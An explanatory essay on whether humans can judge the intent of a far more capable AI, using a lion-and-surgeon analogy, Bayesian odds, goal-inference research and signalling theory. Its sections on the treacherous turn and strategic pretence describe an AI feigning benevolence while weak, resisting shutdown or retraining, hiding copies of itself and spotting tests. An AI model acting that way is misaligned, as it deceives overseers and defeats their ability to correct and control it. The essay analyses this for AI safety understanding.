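# Can Humans Judge Whether a Far More Intelligent System Is Benevolent? The Lion-and-Surgeon Analogy and Its Limits

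## What does the lion-and-surgeon analogy claim?

The lion-and-surgeon analogy is an argument about whether a weaker mind can judge the intentions of a much stronger one. It compares a wild lion undergoing surgery with people who must decide whether to trust an artificial intelligence (AI) system far more capable than they are. The lion cannot tell whether the surgeon is saving its life or killing it, and on this view people would be no better at judging the AI's intentions. The puzzle is older than computers, but the argument belongs to the debate about AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm.

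The comparison has no known author. Kim Dae-shik, a professor at the South Korean university KAIST, makes a similar one in the newspaper column *The bittersweet desire for intelligence*. Kim writes that if a machine discovered physics beyond human comprehension, people might become pets who receive conclusions without explanations, since nobody needs to explain a veterinarian's prescription to a dog. Religious writers have told similar stories about God, such as Peter Kreeft's about a trapped bear and C. S. Lewis's about a surgeon.

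### The case from both sides

Suppose a poacher's wire snare is cutting into a lion's neck, and vets come to remove it. The lion sees a vehicle approach, hears a crack and feels a sting in its flank. Its legs give way, and people stand over it while it can neither attack nor run. If the drug paralyses the lion without fully numbing it, the lion also feels a blade open its skin. Good veterinary practice would prevent that, but not the dart, the collapse or the sore neck on waking. The things that usually pierce a lion's skin, such as horns, teeth and bullets, do damage, so nothing in its life has given it the idea of an injury done for its own good.

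The surgeon, however, sees a wire close to the windpipe, infected flesh around it, and an animal that will die within days without treatment. The team has to dart the lion because it would maul them if it were conscious, and the surgeon has to cut because skin has grown over the wire. Every step that frightens or hurts the lion is part of a plan to keep it alive.

A trafficker who wants the lion for its bones may use the same rifle and the same drug as the surgeon. Until the lion loses consciousness, the two encounters can match in every detail it is able to perceive. They differ in facts about infection, anatomy and purpose, for which the lion has no concepts. The analogy depends on the lion being unable to use this information even if someone supplied it.

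### Superintelligence, intent and benevolence

In the AI version, the surgeon is a *superintelligence*. *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?* (Rafizadeh) quotes the standard definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, of an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The breadth matters because, as Wilks (2019) pointed out in a lecture on Bostrom's ideas, computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains from arithmetic to chess without being considered superintelligent.

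The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between the agent being judged and the one judging it. The *overseer* is whoever must decide whether to trust the more capable agent: a person, an institution, or a weaker AI system acting on people's behalf. *Intent* means the goals that explain why an agent chose an action, not the action itself or its results. The surgeon and the trafficker use the dart rifle in the same way but with different intent.

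An agent is *benevolent* if it values the good of those it affects as an end in itself, and not only while helping them serves its other goals. This is close to the theological sense, which *ASI as the New God* (2024), a paper on religious attitudes to superintelligence, defines as promoting the welfare of others out of selfless goodwill. The last condition is the difficult part of the definition. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building such systems, distinguishes machines that genuinely care about what people want from machines that only act as if they do. The second kind may behave exactly like the first for as long as helping people also serves its other goals.

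Benevolence differs from obedience. *Keep the Future Human* describes a spectrum from a system loyal to its user to a more "sovereign" one that follows its own goals while still acting broadly in the common interest. The surgeon belongs near the sovereign end, because a lion that could give orders would order the surgeon to leave. Obedience can also go wrong without any ill will. Kim imagines a machine that is asked to get rid of tedious office meetings and gets rid of the company. In another of Kim's examples, a machine is asked to make sure that a traveller does not miss a flight, so it hacks the airport and shuts it down.

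Benevolence is also different from competence. A kind surgeon with poor technique may kill the lion, and a skilled trafficker may keep it in excellent health until the sale. Rafizadeh suggests that the highest levels of intelligence may favour kindness and cooperation, and remarks that the most intelligent people tend to be among the kindest. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) rejects this inference, citing Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It adds that plenty of intelligent humans in sophisticated societies have shown no benevolence. Impressions of clever acquaintances are weak evidence about machines, which have a different origin. The counterexamples leave open whether competence makes goodwill more likely, but they show that it does not guarantee goodwill. That is enough for the lion-and-surgeon argument,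 because an overseer who sees great skill cannot tell from the skill alone whose good it serves.

### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. The actions of a superintelligence will be incomprehensible to its human overseers, who could not grasp their workings or purpose even with an explanation.
2. Overseers can judge an agent's intent only from its actions.
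3. Therefore overseers cannot judge the intent of a superintelligence.
4. Therefore they can neither trust it nor rightly distrust it.

Both premises have defenders who don't use the analogy. In *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, Cook gives the popular version of the first, that by definition nobody will have any idea what a superintelligence can do or what it is up to. *ASI as the New God* comes close to the second. It expects explanations to fail as systems grow more complex, and concludes that people will have to evaluate a superintelligence by its decisions, "just like everyone".

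The first conclusion depends on two assumptions that are not in the premises and are not obvious. One is that humans cannot understand any of the system's actions that bear on its intent. If they can understand some, an overseer can start from those. The other is that an action the overseer does not understand carries no information about the goals behind it. The word "only" in the second premise is also a weak point, because the people who build a machine choose its training and can examine its internal workings, while a lion has no comparable access to its surgeon.

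The final step depends on an ambiguity in the word "distrust". Distrusting an agent can mean believing that it is hostile, which requires evidence. It can also mean declining to depend on the agent, and a lack of evidence may be reason enough for that. Someone who refuses to give a stranger their house keys is not accusing the stranger of theft. So even if overseers could form no view of a superintelligence's intent, they could still reasonably withhold power from it.

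People who use the argument tend to overlook that its conclusion applies to optimists and pessimists alike. Cook says that nobody can fathom a superintelligence's goals, then assumes that it will probably have no more regard for people than people have for ants or spiders. In a debate that Shapira published as *AI Superseding Humanity is a GOOD Thing?!*, his opponent Lumpenspace, an advocate of faster AI development, makes the same mistake on the optimistic side, insisting both that nobody can predict how a superintelligence thinks and that it will not have boring goals. If humans cannot understand a superintelligence's goals, neither prediction has any support.

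### Prediction, evaluation and inference

The lion cannot predict what the surgeon will do, evaluate what the surgeon has done, or infer why the surgeon did it. Because these three failures happen together in the story, a reader can easily treat proof of one as proof of the others.

The inability to *predict* has the most formal treatment. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) argues for it by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI*. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of superintelligence as smarter than any person. The proof excludes precise and consistent prediction of specific actions, but a person could still get many of them right, and Yampolskiy allows that statistical forecasts may do better than chance.

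People can sometimes predict the outcome of a more intelligent system's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, illustrates this with the chess program Stockfish 17. A human opponent cannot predict Stockfish's moves, since that would take equal skill at chess, but can confidently predict that it will win. As a player gets smarter, its moves become harder to predict and its success becomes easier to predict. This limits the claim that humans are helpless before a superior mind, although it helps an overseer less than one might hope. The prediction about Stockfish works because everybody already knows that its programmers built it to win at chess. When a system's goal is unknown, the same reasoning shows only that the system will probably achieve that goal, whatever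 it is.

The inability to *evaluate* concerns the action after it has taken place. The important text here is Yampolskiy's *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which opens with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we could not understand him. (The surgical analogy reverses the roles, so that the lion is the one who fails to understand.) Yampolskiy gives the example of a system that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. A complete account of a decision would list all hundred facts with their numerical weights, but it would not help anyone understand the decision. An account that gave only the two most important facts would be readable but inaccurate, because the other 98 contributed and the decision might have gone differently without them. An explainer far more capable than the listener has to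 give up either accuracy or clarity, as a parent does when a five-year-old asks where babies come from.

Yampolskiy defines incomprehensibility as the impossibility, for any human, of completely understanding a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. Complete understanding is a demanding standard. Human patients don't meet it for their own operations, yet many judge their surgeons reasonably well by whether they recover. The definition also covers only "certain decisions", which is much less than the first premise of the lion argument needs. Some brilliant actions are easy to check afterwards. In another of Yampolskiy's examples, a superhuman chess program sacrifices its queen and then justifies the move by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. A competent player who would never have found the sacrifice can follow the twelve moves. In a more extreme case, from *What Would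 It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer imagines humans farming anteaters, an idea the ants could not grasp even afterwards.

The analogy is about the inability to *infer intent*, which can remain when the other two inabilities are absent. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who never overcharges a customer because honest dealing is good for business. His customers can predict his prices and check their change, but they still do not know whether he cares about them. Conversely, a patient can be sure of a surgeon's good intentions and have no idea what she will do next.

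A weaker mind may also infer a goal and get it wrong. When Shapira used the chess example to argue that a superintelligence would get its way, Lumpenspace replied that a mouse reasoning like this would expect a human to be unbeatable at taking cheese. The mouse is right that the human would win most contests, but it wrongly assumes that the human's goal is one of the few that mice have. Evidence of skill doesn't correct this error. Yampolskiy quotes a passage about a giant alien machine with well-made pipes and superconducting cables. An investigator could conclude that its makers were superhumanly intelligent and that the machine moved energy efficiently, yet still not know what the energy was for.

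### False alarms and missed threats

An overseer can misjudge an agent's intent in two ways. A *false alarm* is judging a benevolent agent to be hostile, and a *missed threat* is judging a hostile or indifferent agent to be benevolent. The lion's mistake about the surgeon is a false alarm, and if it makes the lion bolt before the drug takes hold, the lion dies of the snare.

Most worry about AI is about failing to recognise a threat. Rafizadeh complains that public discussion leans heavily towards catastrophe, with superintelligent systems treating humanity as an obstacle or a resource. In those scenarios, people let a dangerous system proceed because nothing seemed wrong. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* includes a warning that observers may well praise the system for working brilliantly before anyone notices a disaster in the making. Team Ten's *AGI Analogies* (2018), a personal essay,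 gives an animal example. Two cats agree to sit still, but a human with a laser pointer has them running across the carpet within seconds. The cats do not resist, because they do not recognise the red dot as an attack. A lion can make the same mistake. If a breeder feeds it meat every day and will later sell it to trophy hunters, the lion has every reason, as far as it can tell, to think well of him.

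With a given amount of evidence, an overseer can lower the risk of accepting a hostile system only by raising the risk of refusing a benevolent one, and vice versa. A lion that fights everything that pierces its skin will never miss such a threat, but it will also attack every vet. This rule is wrong about the surgeon but sensible for wild lions, because for nearly all of their history no surgeon came near them. For people, the right balance depends on how common each kind of agent is and how much harm each error does. Refusing a benevolent superintelligence could mean going without cures it would have found, while accepting a hostile one could be impossible to undo.

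The surgical case therefore gives no reason to be relaxed about a machine's alarming behaviour. The surgeon's conduct also looked threatening, but a trafficker could use that same fact to reassure the lion. Yampolskiy notes that an advanced system could fit believable lies to the mental capacity of particular listeners, so a hostile system could appeal to hidden good reasons as easily as a benevolent one.

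### Gorillas, ants, sparrows and lions

Writers on AI have long made several different points by comparing humans to animals at the mercy of a cleverer species.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses gorillas as his analogy. In the passage that Transpolitica quotes, he observes that the ancestors of the gorilla accidentally gave rise to the human line, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy beside much more intelligent machines. This is a problem of control, since a gorilla would be no safer even if it understood human intentions perfectly.

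The writer Sam Harris and many others have used ants to illustrate harm without hatred. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) gives the usual version, in which superintelligent beings might wipe out a city with no more hesitation than people feel about destroying an anthill in the path of a new motorway. Stock makes the same point with a hornets' nest in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, though he does not expect such an end.

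In Bostrom's fable, sparrows set out to find an owl chick and train it as their servant. Bostrom says that nobody knows how the story ends, but implies that it ends badly for the sparrows, according to *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The sparrows' mistake is one of timing, because they plan to bring a powerful creature into the nest before they know how to tame it.

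| Comparison | Who uses it | Attitude of the stronger party | Point of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas and humans | Stuart Russell | Mixed, and not decisive | A species can lose control of its future to a more intelligent one |
| Ants and road builders | Sam Harris, among others | Indifferent | Serious harm needs no malice |
| Sparrows and owl | Nick Bostrom | Unknown when the sparrows begin | Taking in a power before knowing how to tame it is reckless |
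| Cats and laser pointer | Team Ten | Manipulative | The weaker party may not recognise an attack |
| Lion and surgeon | No known author | Benevolent | The weaker party may mistake help for an attack |

The stronger party means well only in the lion's case, and the audience knows this because the storyteller has said so. The case shows that benevolent treatment can look hostile to the one receiving it, but not how often this happens. The record of human dealings with animals does not settle the matter either. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025), which uses this record as a model for the risks of superintelligence, lists domestication, experimentation, companionship and consumption. A lion that knew the whole list would still have to work out which of these the person with the dart rifle intended.

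## Can intent be inferred from actions one does not understand?

As the Stockfish example showed, people can predict that a stronger player will win without predicting its moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) says he believes that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays better than an ordinary grandmaster. But Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart and would guess the same next move for both, so his belief affects only how he expects the game to end. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he cannot predict a single turn but is confident enough of arriving to get into the car.

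That confidence depends on his knowing that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans competently and is familiar with the city. If the driver instead meant to rob him in an empty warehouse, the car might take the same turns for most of the journey, and the driver's skill would only make it more likely to reach the warehouse. Likewise, Yudkowsky writes that he can make the chess forecast "because I know, and understand, Kasparov's goals".

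In a companion essay, *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines writing down how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each possible move in any position. A computer then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. On every turn he would make the same forecast for both players, yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. He would also interpret the same surprising move differently depending on what he already believes about the player, assuming that the computer had blundered but that Kasparov had seen something he missed.

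An overseer of a superintelligence has to infer what it wants from what it does. A spectator has a similar problem if he sees a player give away her queen on a chessboard but doesn't know which game she is playing. In ordinary chess, the move is either a deep sacrifice or a blunder. In losing chess, where players try to get rid of their own pieces, it is routine. Knowing either her goal or her skill would help him infer the other, but he knows neither, so he can't tell which of the three explanations is right.

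### What the lion can learn from recovering

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probabilities of two rival explanations. Here the explanations are that the person with the dart rifle is benevolent, like the surgeon, or hostile, like a poacher. ("Hostile" includes people who simply do not care what happens to the lion.) The rule is:

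> odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if benevolent ÷ probability of the evidence if hostile)

Suppose the lion starts with no opinion either way, so the odds are 1:1. Then the dart hits it. Surgeons and poachers use the same rifle and the same drug, so the dart is equally likely to come from either. The fraction in brackets equals 1, and the odds stay at 1:1.

Some days later the lion wakes with the snare gone and the wound healing. If a surgeon shot the dart, the probability of this might be 0.95, since operations occasionally fail. If a poacher did, it might be 0.05. The first is 19 times the second, so even odds become 19:1, and the probability that the person was benevolent rises to 95 per cent. The lion still knows nothing about infection or surgery, but it can tell a sore neck from a healthy one, so it can use the result to judge an intent it could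 not infer from the action.

One hidden assumption in the lion-and-surgeon argument is that an action the overseer does not understand carries no information about the goals behind it. Under Bayes' rule, an action is evidence about an agent's goals if it is more likely under some goals than others, and this can be true even when nobody observing the action understands it. For example, a patient who knows no medicine can still notice that one clinic asks her to bring a relative and another asks her to tell nobody about the appointment.

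However, the calculation requires knowledge of what surgeons and poachers usually do. The figures of 0.95 and 0.05 come from an outsider who has that knowledge, and nobody has a comparable record for superintelligences. The list of explanations also has to include the true one, because evidence cannot raise the probability of an explanation that the observer has never thought of or has given a probability of zero. A lion that recognises only attackers and harmless passers-by will have to treat the surgeon as one or the other.

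The trafficker, unlike the poacher, wants to sell the lion alive and therefore has the wound treated, so he too produces a healthy lion with probability 0.95. With him in the poacher's place, the fraction is 0.95 divided by 0.95, and the odds after the recovery remain 1:1. The trafficker's incentives, not the capability gap, make the recovery worthless as evidence, so a human zoologist who had to judge from it alone would do no better than the lion.

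### Working backwards from behaviour

People constantly infer one another's goals, mostly without noticing. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposes that they do this by running a model of planning in reverse. The observer considers the goals an agent might have, works out how a sensible agent would pursue each one, and gives more probability to the goals that would have made the observed actions likely. This is Bayes' rule again, with some allowance for agents that do not always take the best route.

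In a test of this idea, participants watched animations of a dot crossing a grid with three possible destinations, A, B and C. They were told that the dots were members of an intelligent alien species. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. When a dot went around a wall with a gap, participants thought it was less likely to be heading for B, because a dot going to B would have used the gap. The same detour around a solid wall did not make B seem less likely.

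The best versions of the model matched people's judgments closely, with correlations of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96 in three experiments (1 would be a perfect match). The first two experiments had 16 participants each and the third had 23. The first correlation is less impressive than it looks, because a crude rule (the goal is whatever the agent last moved towards) scored 0.96. The rule scored only 0.54 in the third experiment, which asked people to predict an alien's route from a new starting point after watching its earlier journeys. When an alien repeatedly went out of its way to pass the same spot, participants concluded that it wanted to visit the spot and expected it to do so again.

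The same method can cover goals that concern other agents, which is closer to the question of benevolence. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) models how people decide whether one agent is helping or hindering another that is trying to climb a hill or open a box. The model fits people's judgments better than one based on simple visual cues. But recognising help requires knowing what the other agent is trying to do and what stands in its way. An observer who knew only that the lion was trying to escape and the surgeon was stopping it would conclude that the surgeon was hindering the lion. Recognising help also doesn't establish benevolence, since someone who pushes a climber up a hill may do it out of kindness or for a fee.

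People could infer the goals of aliens whose minds they knew nothing about, but this is less encouraging than it may seem because the researchers had supplied most of the information they needed. Participants saw the whole maze, including every wall and gap. They knew that the dots were pursuing goals, and in the first two experiments letters marked the possible goals. Baker and colleagues point out that their model also assumes that agents prefer shorter routes, that they act more or less rationally and that their actions have the effects they intend.

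When an AI system is far more capable than its overseers, they may not know what options it had, which makes its intent hard to infer from what it chose. Suppose a system that manages a hospital's budget buys a large amount of computing power, and its overseers know of no cheaper way to schedule operations. They will take the purchase as a sensible step towards the goal they gave it. If the system knew of a much cheaper way, the purchase suggests that it has another goal, but the overseers cannot draw that conclusion without knowing about the cheaper way too. Conversely, a benevolent system might use a better method that its overseers do not recognise, and they would find its behaviour senseless or sinister.

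### Goals and mistakes

An observer can explain any path by supposing that the agent wanted to visit each point along it. Baker and colleagues deal with this by giving complicated goals a lower probability from the start, so that people accept them only when simple ones fit the path badly. Scientists do much the same when they apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

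*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that observing an agent's behaviour is not enough to infer its preferences when the observer does not know how rational the agent is. The paper divides an agent into two parts. The *reward function* specifies how much the agent values each action in each situation. The *planner* turns those values into behaviour, and it includes all the agent's reasoning, biases and errors. Observers see only the behaviour that the two parts produce together.

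Their first theorem is that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. The proof takes one line, because there is always a possible planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the agent values. Applied to the operation on the lion, this allows at least three accounts of the surgeon:

- She wants the lion to live and is good at surgery.
- She wants nothing in particular and performs these movements regardless.
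- She wants the lion to die, but at every step she chooses the action that serves this goal worst.

All three predict every cut and stitch. Watching more operations does not help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

The third account is absurd, but it can't be rejected as needlessly complicated, because it is hardly more complicated than the first. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that can describe it. Reversing both the surgeon's goal and the planner turns the good surgeon into the perfectly incompetent killer and adds very little to the program's length. The account in which she wants nothing is among the shortest available. The true account of a human being is probably longer, because it has to specify human values and biases in detail, though Armstrong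 and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language that gives any chosen explanation a very short description.

People must therefore rely on something other than simplicity when they judge each other successfully. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People cannot have learned them from observation alone. They must also share many of them, since they often agree about what others want and where others have gone wrong.

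The paper is about machines that try to learn human preferences. An overseer judging an AI has the opposite task, but the first theorem holds for any agent because its proof doesn't require the agent to be human. It is harder to say whether the assumptions that let humans infer each other's preferences still hold when the agent is far more capable than the observer.

Some of the assumptions needed to infer intent may become safer when the system is superintelligent. A superintelligence is by definition good at getting what it wants in almost any field, so an overseer can rule out the possibility that it is hostile and helps people only because it fails at everything it attempts. The overseer could also assume something close to full rationality, without having to allow for the tiredness, superstition and bad arithmetic that affect human behavior.

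However, knowing that the system chooses well helps only an overseer who can tell what choosing well would look like for each possible goal, and the capability gap removes that ability. Assumptions about which goals are likely are also less reliable for a machine than for a person. A person can guess that a stranger wants food, company and respect because nearly everyone does, owing to a common biology and upbringing that a machine lacks. The machine's designers do know how they trained it, which may be a better basis for assumptions about its goals than human nature.

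The theorem is also less damaging to trust than it first appears. An overseer who knew what a system would do in every situation would know whether it would ever harm anyone, and would have little practical need to know its intent. Real overseers want to know a system's intent because they have seen only some of its behaviour and must predict the rest.

Observers may be unable to infer the goals of even a perfectly rational agent, because different goals can lead to the same action in the situations they have observed. Armstrong and Mindermann note that observers could in principle resolve this ambiguity by watching the agent in a wide enough range of environments. A benevolent system and a hostile one would eventually act differently. But the difference is most likely to appear when the system has enough power to do as it likes, and an overseer cannot observe how it uses that power without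 first granting it. Staged tests of this situation help only if the system believes they are real, and researchers have begun to measure how often models recognise a test.

### The treacherous turn

The best-known description of an agent that exploits this difficulty is Bostrom's *treacherous turn*, in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak, then pursues its own goals once it is too strong to stop. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a research discussion website, explains why a system might change its behaviour as it gains power. A weak agent gets more from trade and cooperation than from a fight, so it can look as if it cares about other people's interests, but a strong one may be able to take what it wants by force. A weak agent also runs the risk that its operators will shut it down or change its goals, while a strong one can resist them.

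The system need not hate anybody. Its goals are the same before and after the turn, and only its opportunities change. Bostrom adds that a hostile system may behave better as it becomes more intelligent, because it gets better at seeing what its operators want. The operators may then conclude that greater intelligence makes systems safer and give the next version more freedom.

This is strategic pretence, which means acting as a benevolent agent would for as long as that serves other goals. The earlier calculation about the trafficker assumed that every hostile agent would pretend, but an overseer might reasonably be less certain. Suppose a hostile agent pretends with some fixed probability. The lion recovers 95 times in 100 if the agent pretends, the same rate as with the surgeon, and only 5 times in 100 if it does not. The lion starts at odds of 1:1 and meets the same person at each of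 several operations.

| Chance that a hostile agent pretends | Odds of benevolence after one recovery | After three recoveries | After any number of recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19:1 | 6,859:1 | No upper limit |
| 1 in 100 | 16:1 | 98.6:1 | Never above 100:1 |
| 1 in 10 | 6.8:1 | Just under 10:1 | Never above 10:1 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.9:1 | Just under 2:1 | Never above 2:1 |
| Certain | 1:1 | 1:1 | 1:1 |

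If nobody pretends, a few good results are close to proof of benevolence. Even a one-in-ten chance of pretence limits the odds of benevolence to 10:1, and the lion almost reaches that limit after three recoveries. A thousand more would add almost nothing, because the lion has by then ruled out open enemies, and only friends and pretenders remain. Bertrand Russell's chicken has a similarly uninformative record, since the farmer feeds it every day until he wrings its neck.

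A real pretender might be imperfect. Suppose every hostile system pretends to be benevolent, but gives itself away in one task out of a hundred by doing something no benevolent system would do. If the overseer can recognise such slips, each clean task is slight evidence of benevolence. After 458 clean tasks, odds of benevolence that began at 1:1 have passed 99:1. If the system slips only once in ten thousand tasks, reaching the same odds takes about 46,000 clean tasks. A larger capability gap is likely to make slips rarer and harder to notice, so the overseer needs a longer record as the system improves.

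If a benevolent system and a clever hostile one would behave equally well, good behaviour does not change the odds that a system is benevolent, so it is not a reason for suspicion. An overseer who had good reasons to trust the system beforehand, such as knowledge of how its designers built it, still has those reasons afterwards. Bad behaviour remains informative. For example, most benevolent systems would not try to copy themselves to an outside server, and neither would a hostile system that was carefully pretending to be benevolent.

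Overseers cannot rule out a treacherous turn by watching a system behave well, and their observations don't show how likely one is. The system would need goals that extend into the future, an understanding that people are judging it, and some expectation of a better opportunity later. If it lacked any of these, it would have no reason to wait.

### Signals that an enemy would not send

A gazelle that has noticed a hunting lion sometimes leaps high into the air instead of running away at once. Many biologists think the leap shows the lion how fit the gazelle is, because a weak animal could not spare the time and energy. If so, both animals benefit by avoiding a chase the lion would lose. Economists and biologists use signalling theory to study when one party can believe what another conveys about itself.

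*Cheap talk* is a message that takes no effort to send and commits the sender to nothing. It can be useful between parties who want the same thing, such as two drivers agreeing which side of the road to use. But the listener can't rely on it when a hostile sender would gain from being believed. A superintelligence that announces its good intentions provides almost no evidence of them, since a hostile one would make the same announcement.

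A *costly signal* is more convincing if it deters the wrong senders. In the economist Michael Spence's example, employers can treat a degree as a sign of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able workers find it easier to earn than less able ones do. Spence's workers and the gazelles both signal ability, and they succeed because less capable senders find the signal harder to produce. This does not carry over to intent, because a hostile superintelligence may be as capable as a benevolent one and so able to perform the same feats just as easily.

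Requiring a feat that uses more resources does not solve the problem and may make it worse. Suppose a benevolent system would give up as much as 10 units of resources to win people's trust, and a hostile one, which plans to use that trust to seize everything, would give up as much as 100. If a signal uses 5 units for either system, both will send it, which economists call *pooling*, and the overseer learns nothing. If it uses 50 units for either, only the hostile system will send it. The signal picks out the benevolent system only if it uses less than 10 units for that system and more than 100 for the hostile one.

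Most of the things that make a person's promise convincing would take a superintelligence little effort or sacrifice. It could write a thousand-page justification of its conduct in moments, so length and care would not show sincerity. It could give away a fortune and earn it back. It could perhaps cure a disease in an afternoon, however much that helped the patients. Long service might be a better signal if a hostile system risked losing its chance by waiting, for example because its operators might replace it or a rival system might get ahead. Without such risks, a ten-year delay may matter little to a machine that does not age and expects to control the next thousand years.

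The signals most likely to still require a sacrifice are those in which a system gives up the means of doing harm. A hostile system that lets its operators remove its access to weapons, money or other computers loses the opportunity it was waiting for, which was worth 100 units in the example. A benevolent system loses only the good it could have done with that access. Accepting shutdown or retraining works similarly, because a hostile system then risks never reaching its goal. A benevolent system may also have something to lose, just as the surgeon can no longer treat the lion if she hands over her dart rifle to reassure it.

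These signals are informative only if the surrender is real. A system that has hidden a copy of itself elsewhere can accept shutdown without losing anything, and one that can break through its operators' restrictions gives up nothing by agreeing to them. The overseer must therefore be able to check the surrender, but a more capable system has more ways to fake it. Checking may still be easier than judging the system's plans, because it concerns facts such as which machines have power and which cables lead out of the building. A real surrender also protects the overseer, whatever the system's intent.

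### How sure does an overseer need to be?

An overseer with evidence of this kind will rarely be certain, so the practical question is how much confidence is enough. Let *p* be the probability that the system is benevolent. If the overseer trusts it and it is benevolent, people gain an amount *G*. If the overseer trusts it and it is hostile, they lose an amount *L*. Refusing changes nothing and counts as zero. The average result of trusting is then

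> *p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is greater than zero only if *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*). The overseer therefore needs *p* to be above 50 per cent if the loss equals the gain, and above 99 per cent if the loss is 99 times the gain.

In terms of odds, the same condition is that the odds of benevolence must be greater than *L*:*G*, which here is 99:1. The lion's single recovery gave only 19:1, even on the generous assumption that no hostile agent would pretend to be benevolent. If some would, the limits in the table apply. An overseer who starts at 1:1 and has only good behaviour to go on can pass 99:1 only if fewer than about one hostile agent in 99 would pretend. Few overseers could be confident that pretence is so rare, since a capable hostile agent has a strong reason to pretend.

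The lion itself should use a much lower threshold. If it refuses treatment, it will die of the snare within days. If the person with the rifle is a poacher, the lion loses only those few days, while a surgeon could give it years. Compared with refusing, *L* is small and *G* is large, so even a slight chance that the person is a surgeon justifies taking the dart. People disagree about AI partly for this reason. Someone who thinks humanity faces disaster without a superintelligence's help is in something like the lion's position, and can rationally accept a greater risk than someone who thinks humanity can manage without it.

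The threshold also depends on whether the loss is reversible. If the overseer can notice a mistake and take back control, *L* is only the damage done in the meantime. With a loss of 1 and a gain of 1, the threshold falls to 50 per cent, and the overseer can learn by trying. If the hostile system cannot be removed, *L* includes everything that people would have done with the future, including any chance to trust a better system later. Small trials do not solve this problem, because a hostile system that has little to gain from betraying its overseers over a minor task will do the task well and wait for a better opportunity.

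An irreversible loss also makes repeated decisions dangerous. Suppose that overseers accept a hundred systems over the years and are rightly 99 per cent sure that each is benevolent. If the risks are independent, the probability that all hundred are benevolent is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. The overseers could repair the occasional error if losses were reversible, but if a single hostile system is enough to end human control for good, they face a 63 per cent chance of losing it.

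Some people would call the loss of humanity's future infinite. The threshold for trusting a system would then be 100 per cent, which no evidence can reach, so an overseer could not trust any system with the slightest chance of being hostile. By the same reasoning, the overseer could not refuse any system with the slightest chance of preventing extinction. Infinite values therefore cannot determine whether to trust a system, and the overseer has to decide how many times worse the loss is than the gain.

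An overseer whose confidence passes the threshold need not trust the system immediately, because refusing today usually leaves the choice open tomorrow. Take the same figures, *L* = 99 and *G* = 1, and an overseer who is 99.5 per cent sure. Trusting now is worth 0.995 − 0.495, or 0.5 on average. Suppose that waiting a year would reduce the gain by a tenth but would produce a test that reliably tells the two types apart. Waiting is then worth 0.995 × 0.9, or about 0.9. Trusting at once would be better only if the overseer were more than about 99.9 per cent sure. But the delay is worthwhile only if it brings evidence that a patient hostile system could not also produce. Another year of good service would not provide that evidence, but a year spent learning to examine the system's internal workings might.

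## How well do animals judge what humans intend?

The lion-and-surgeon story assumes that a lion has no insight into what a person wants. Researchers have tested this assumption on other species for more than twenty years, mostly in experiments with food. Their main difficulty is that an animal can react sensibly to a person without understanding the person's intentions. A dog that runs to its owner when she fills its bowl may know that she means to feed it, or it may just have seen the food. When people succeed, the result matches the intention, so an observer can't tell which of them the dog is responding to. Researchers therefore study how animals react when people try to do something and fail.

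### Unwilling or unable

In the "unwilling versus unable" experiment, a person feeds an animal through a gap in a transparent panel until it expects the next piece. Then she holds out more food. In the unwilling condition, she pulls it back at the last moment, as if teasing. In the unable conditions, she tries to hand it over but clumsily drops it on her own side, or finds the gap blocked. The animal gets no food in any condition, so if it reacts differently to the teasing, it must be responding to something other than the result.

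Human babies begin to make this distinction in their first year. *Unwilling versus unable* (Behne, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005) tested them with toys instead of food. Babies of 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient with an adult who would not give them a toy than with one who could not. Six-month-olds showed no sign of telling the two apart.

A year earlier, Call, Hare and colleagues had reported a similar difference in chimpanzees in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*. The chimpanzees did more to get the food from an unwilling person and left her sooner. But the study tested only twelve chimpanzees, and each measure distinguished the unwilling person from only one of two kinds of unable person. According to Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *Unwilling or unable?*, the chimpanzees begged and made demands more often when the person teased them than when an obstacle stopped her, but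 not significantly more often than when she was clumsy. They left the teasing person sooner than the clumsy one, but not significantly sooner than the obstructed one.

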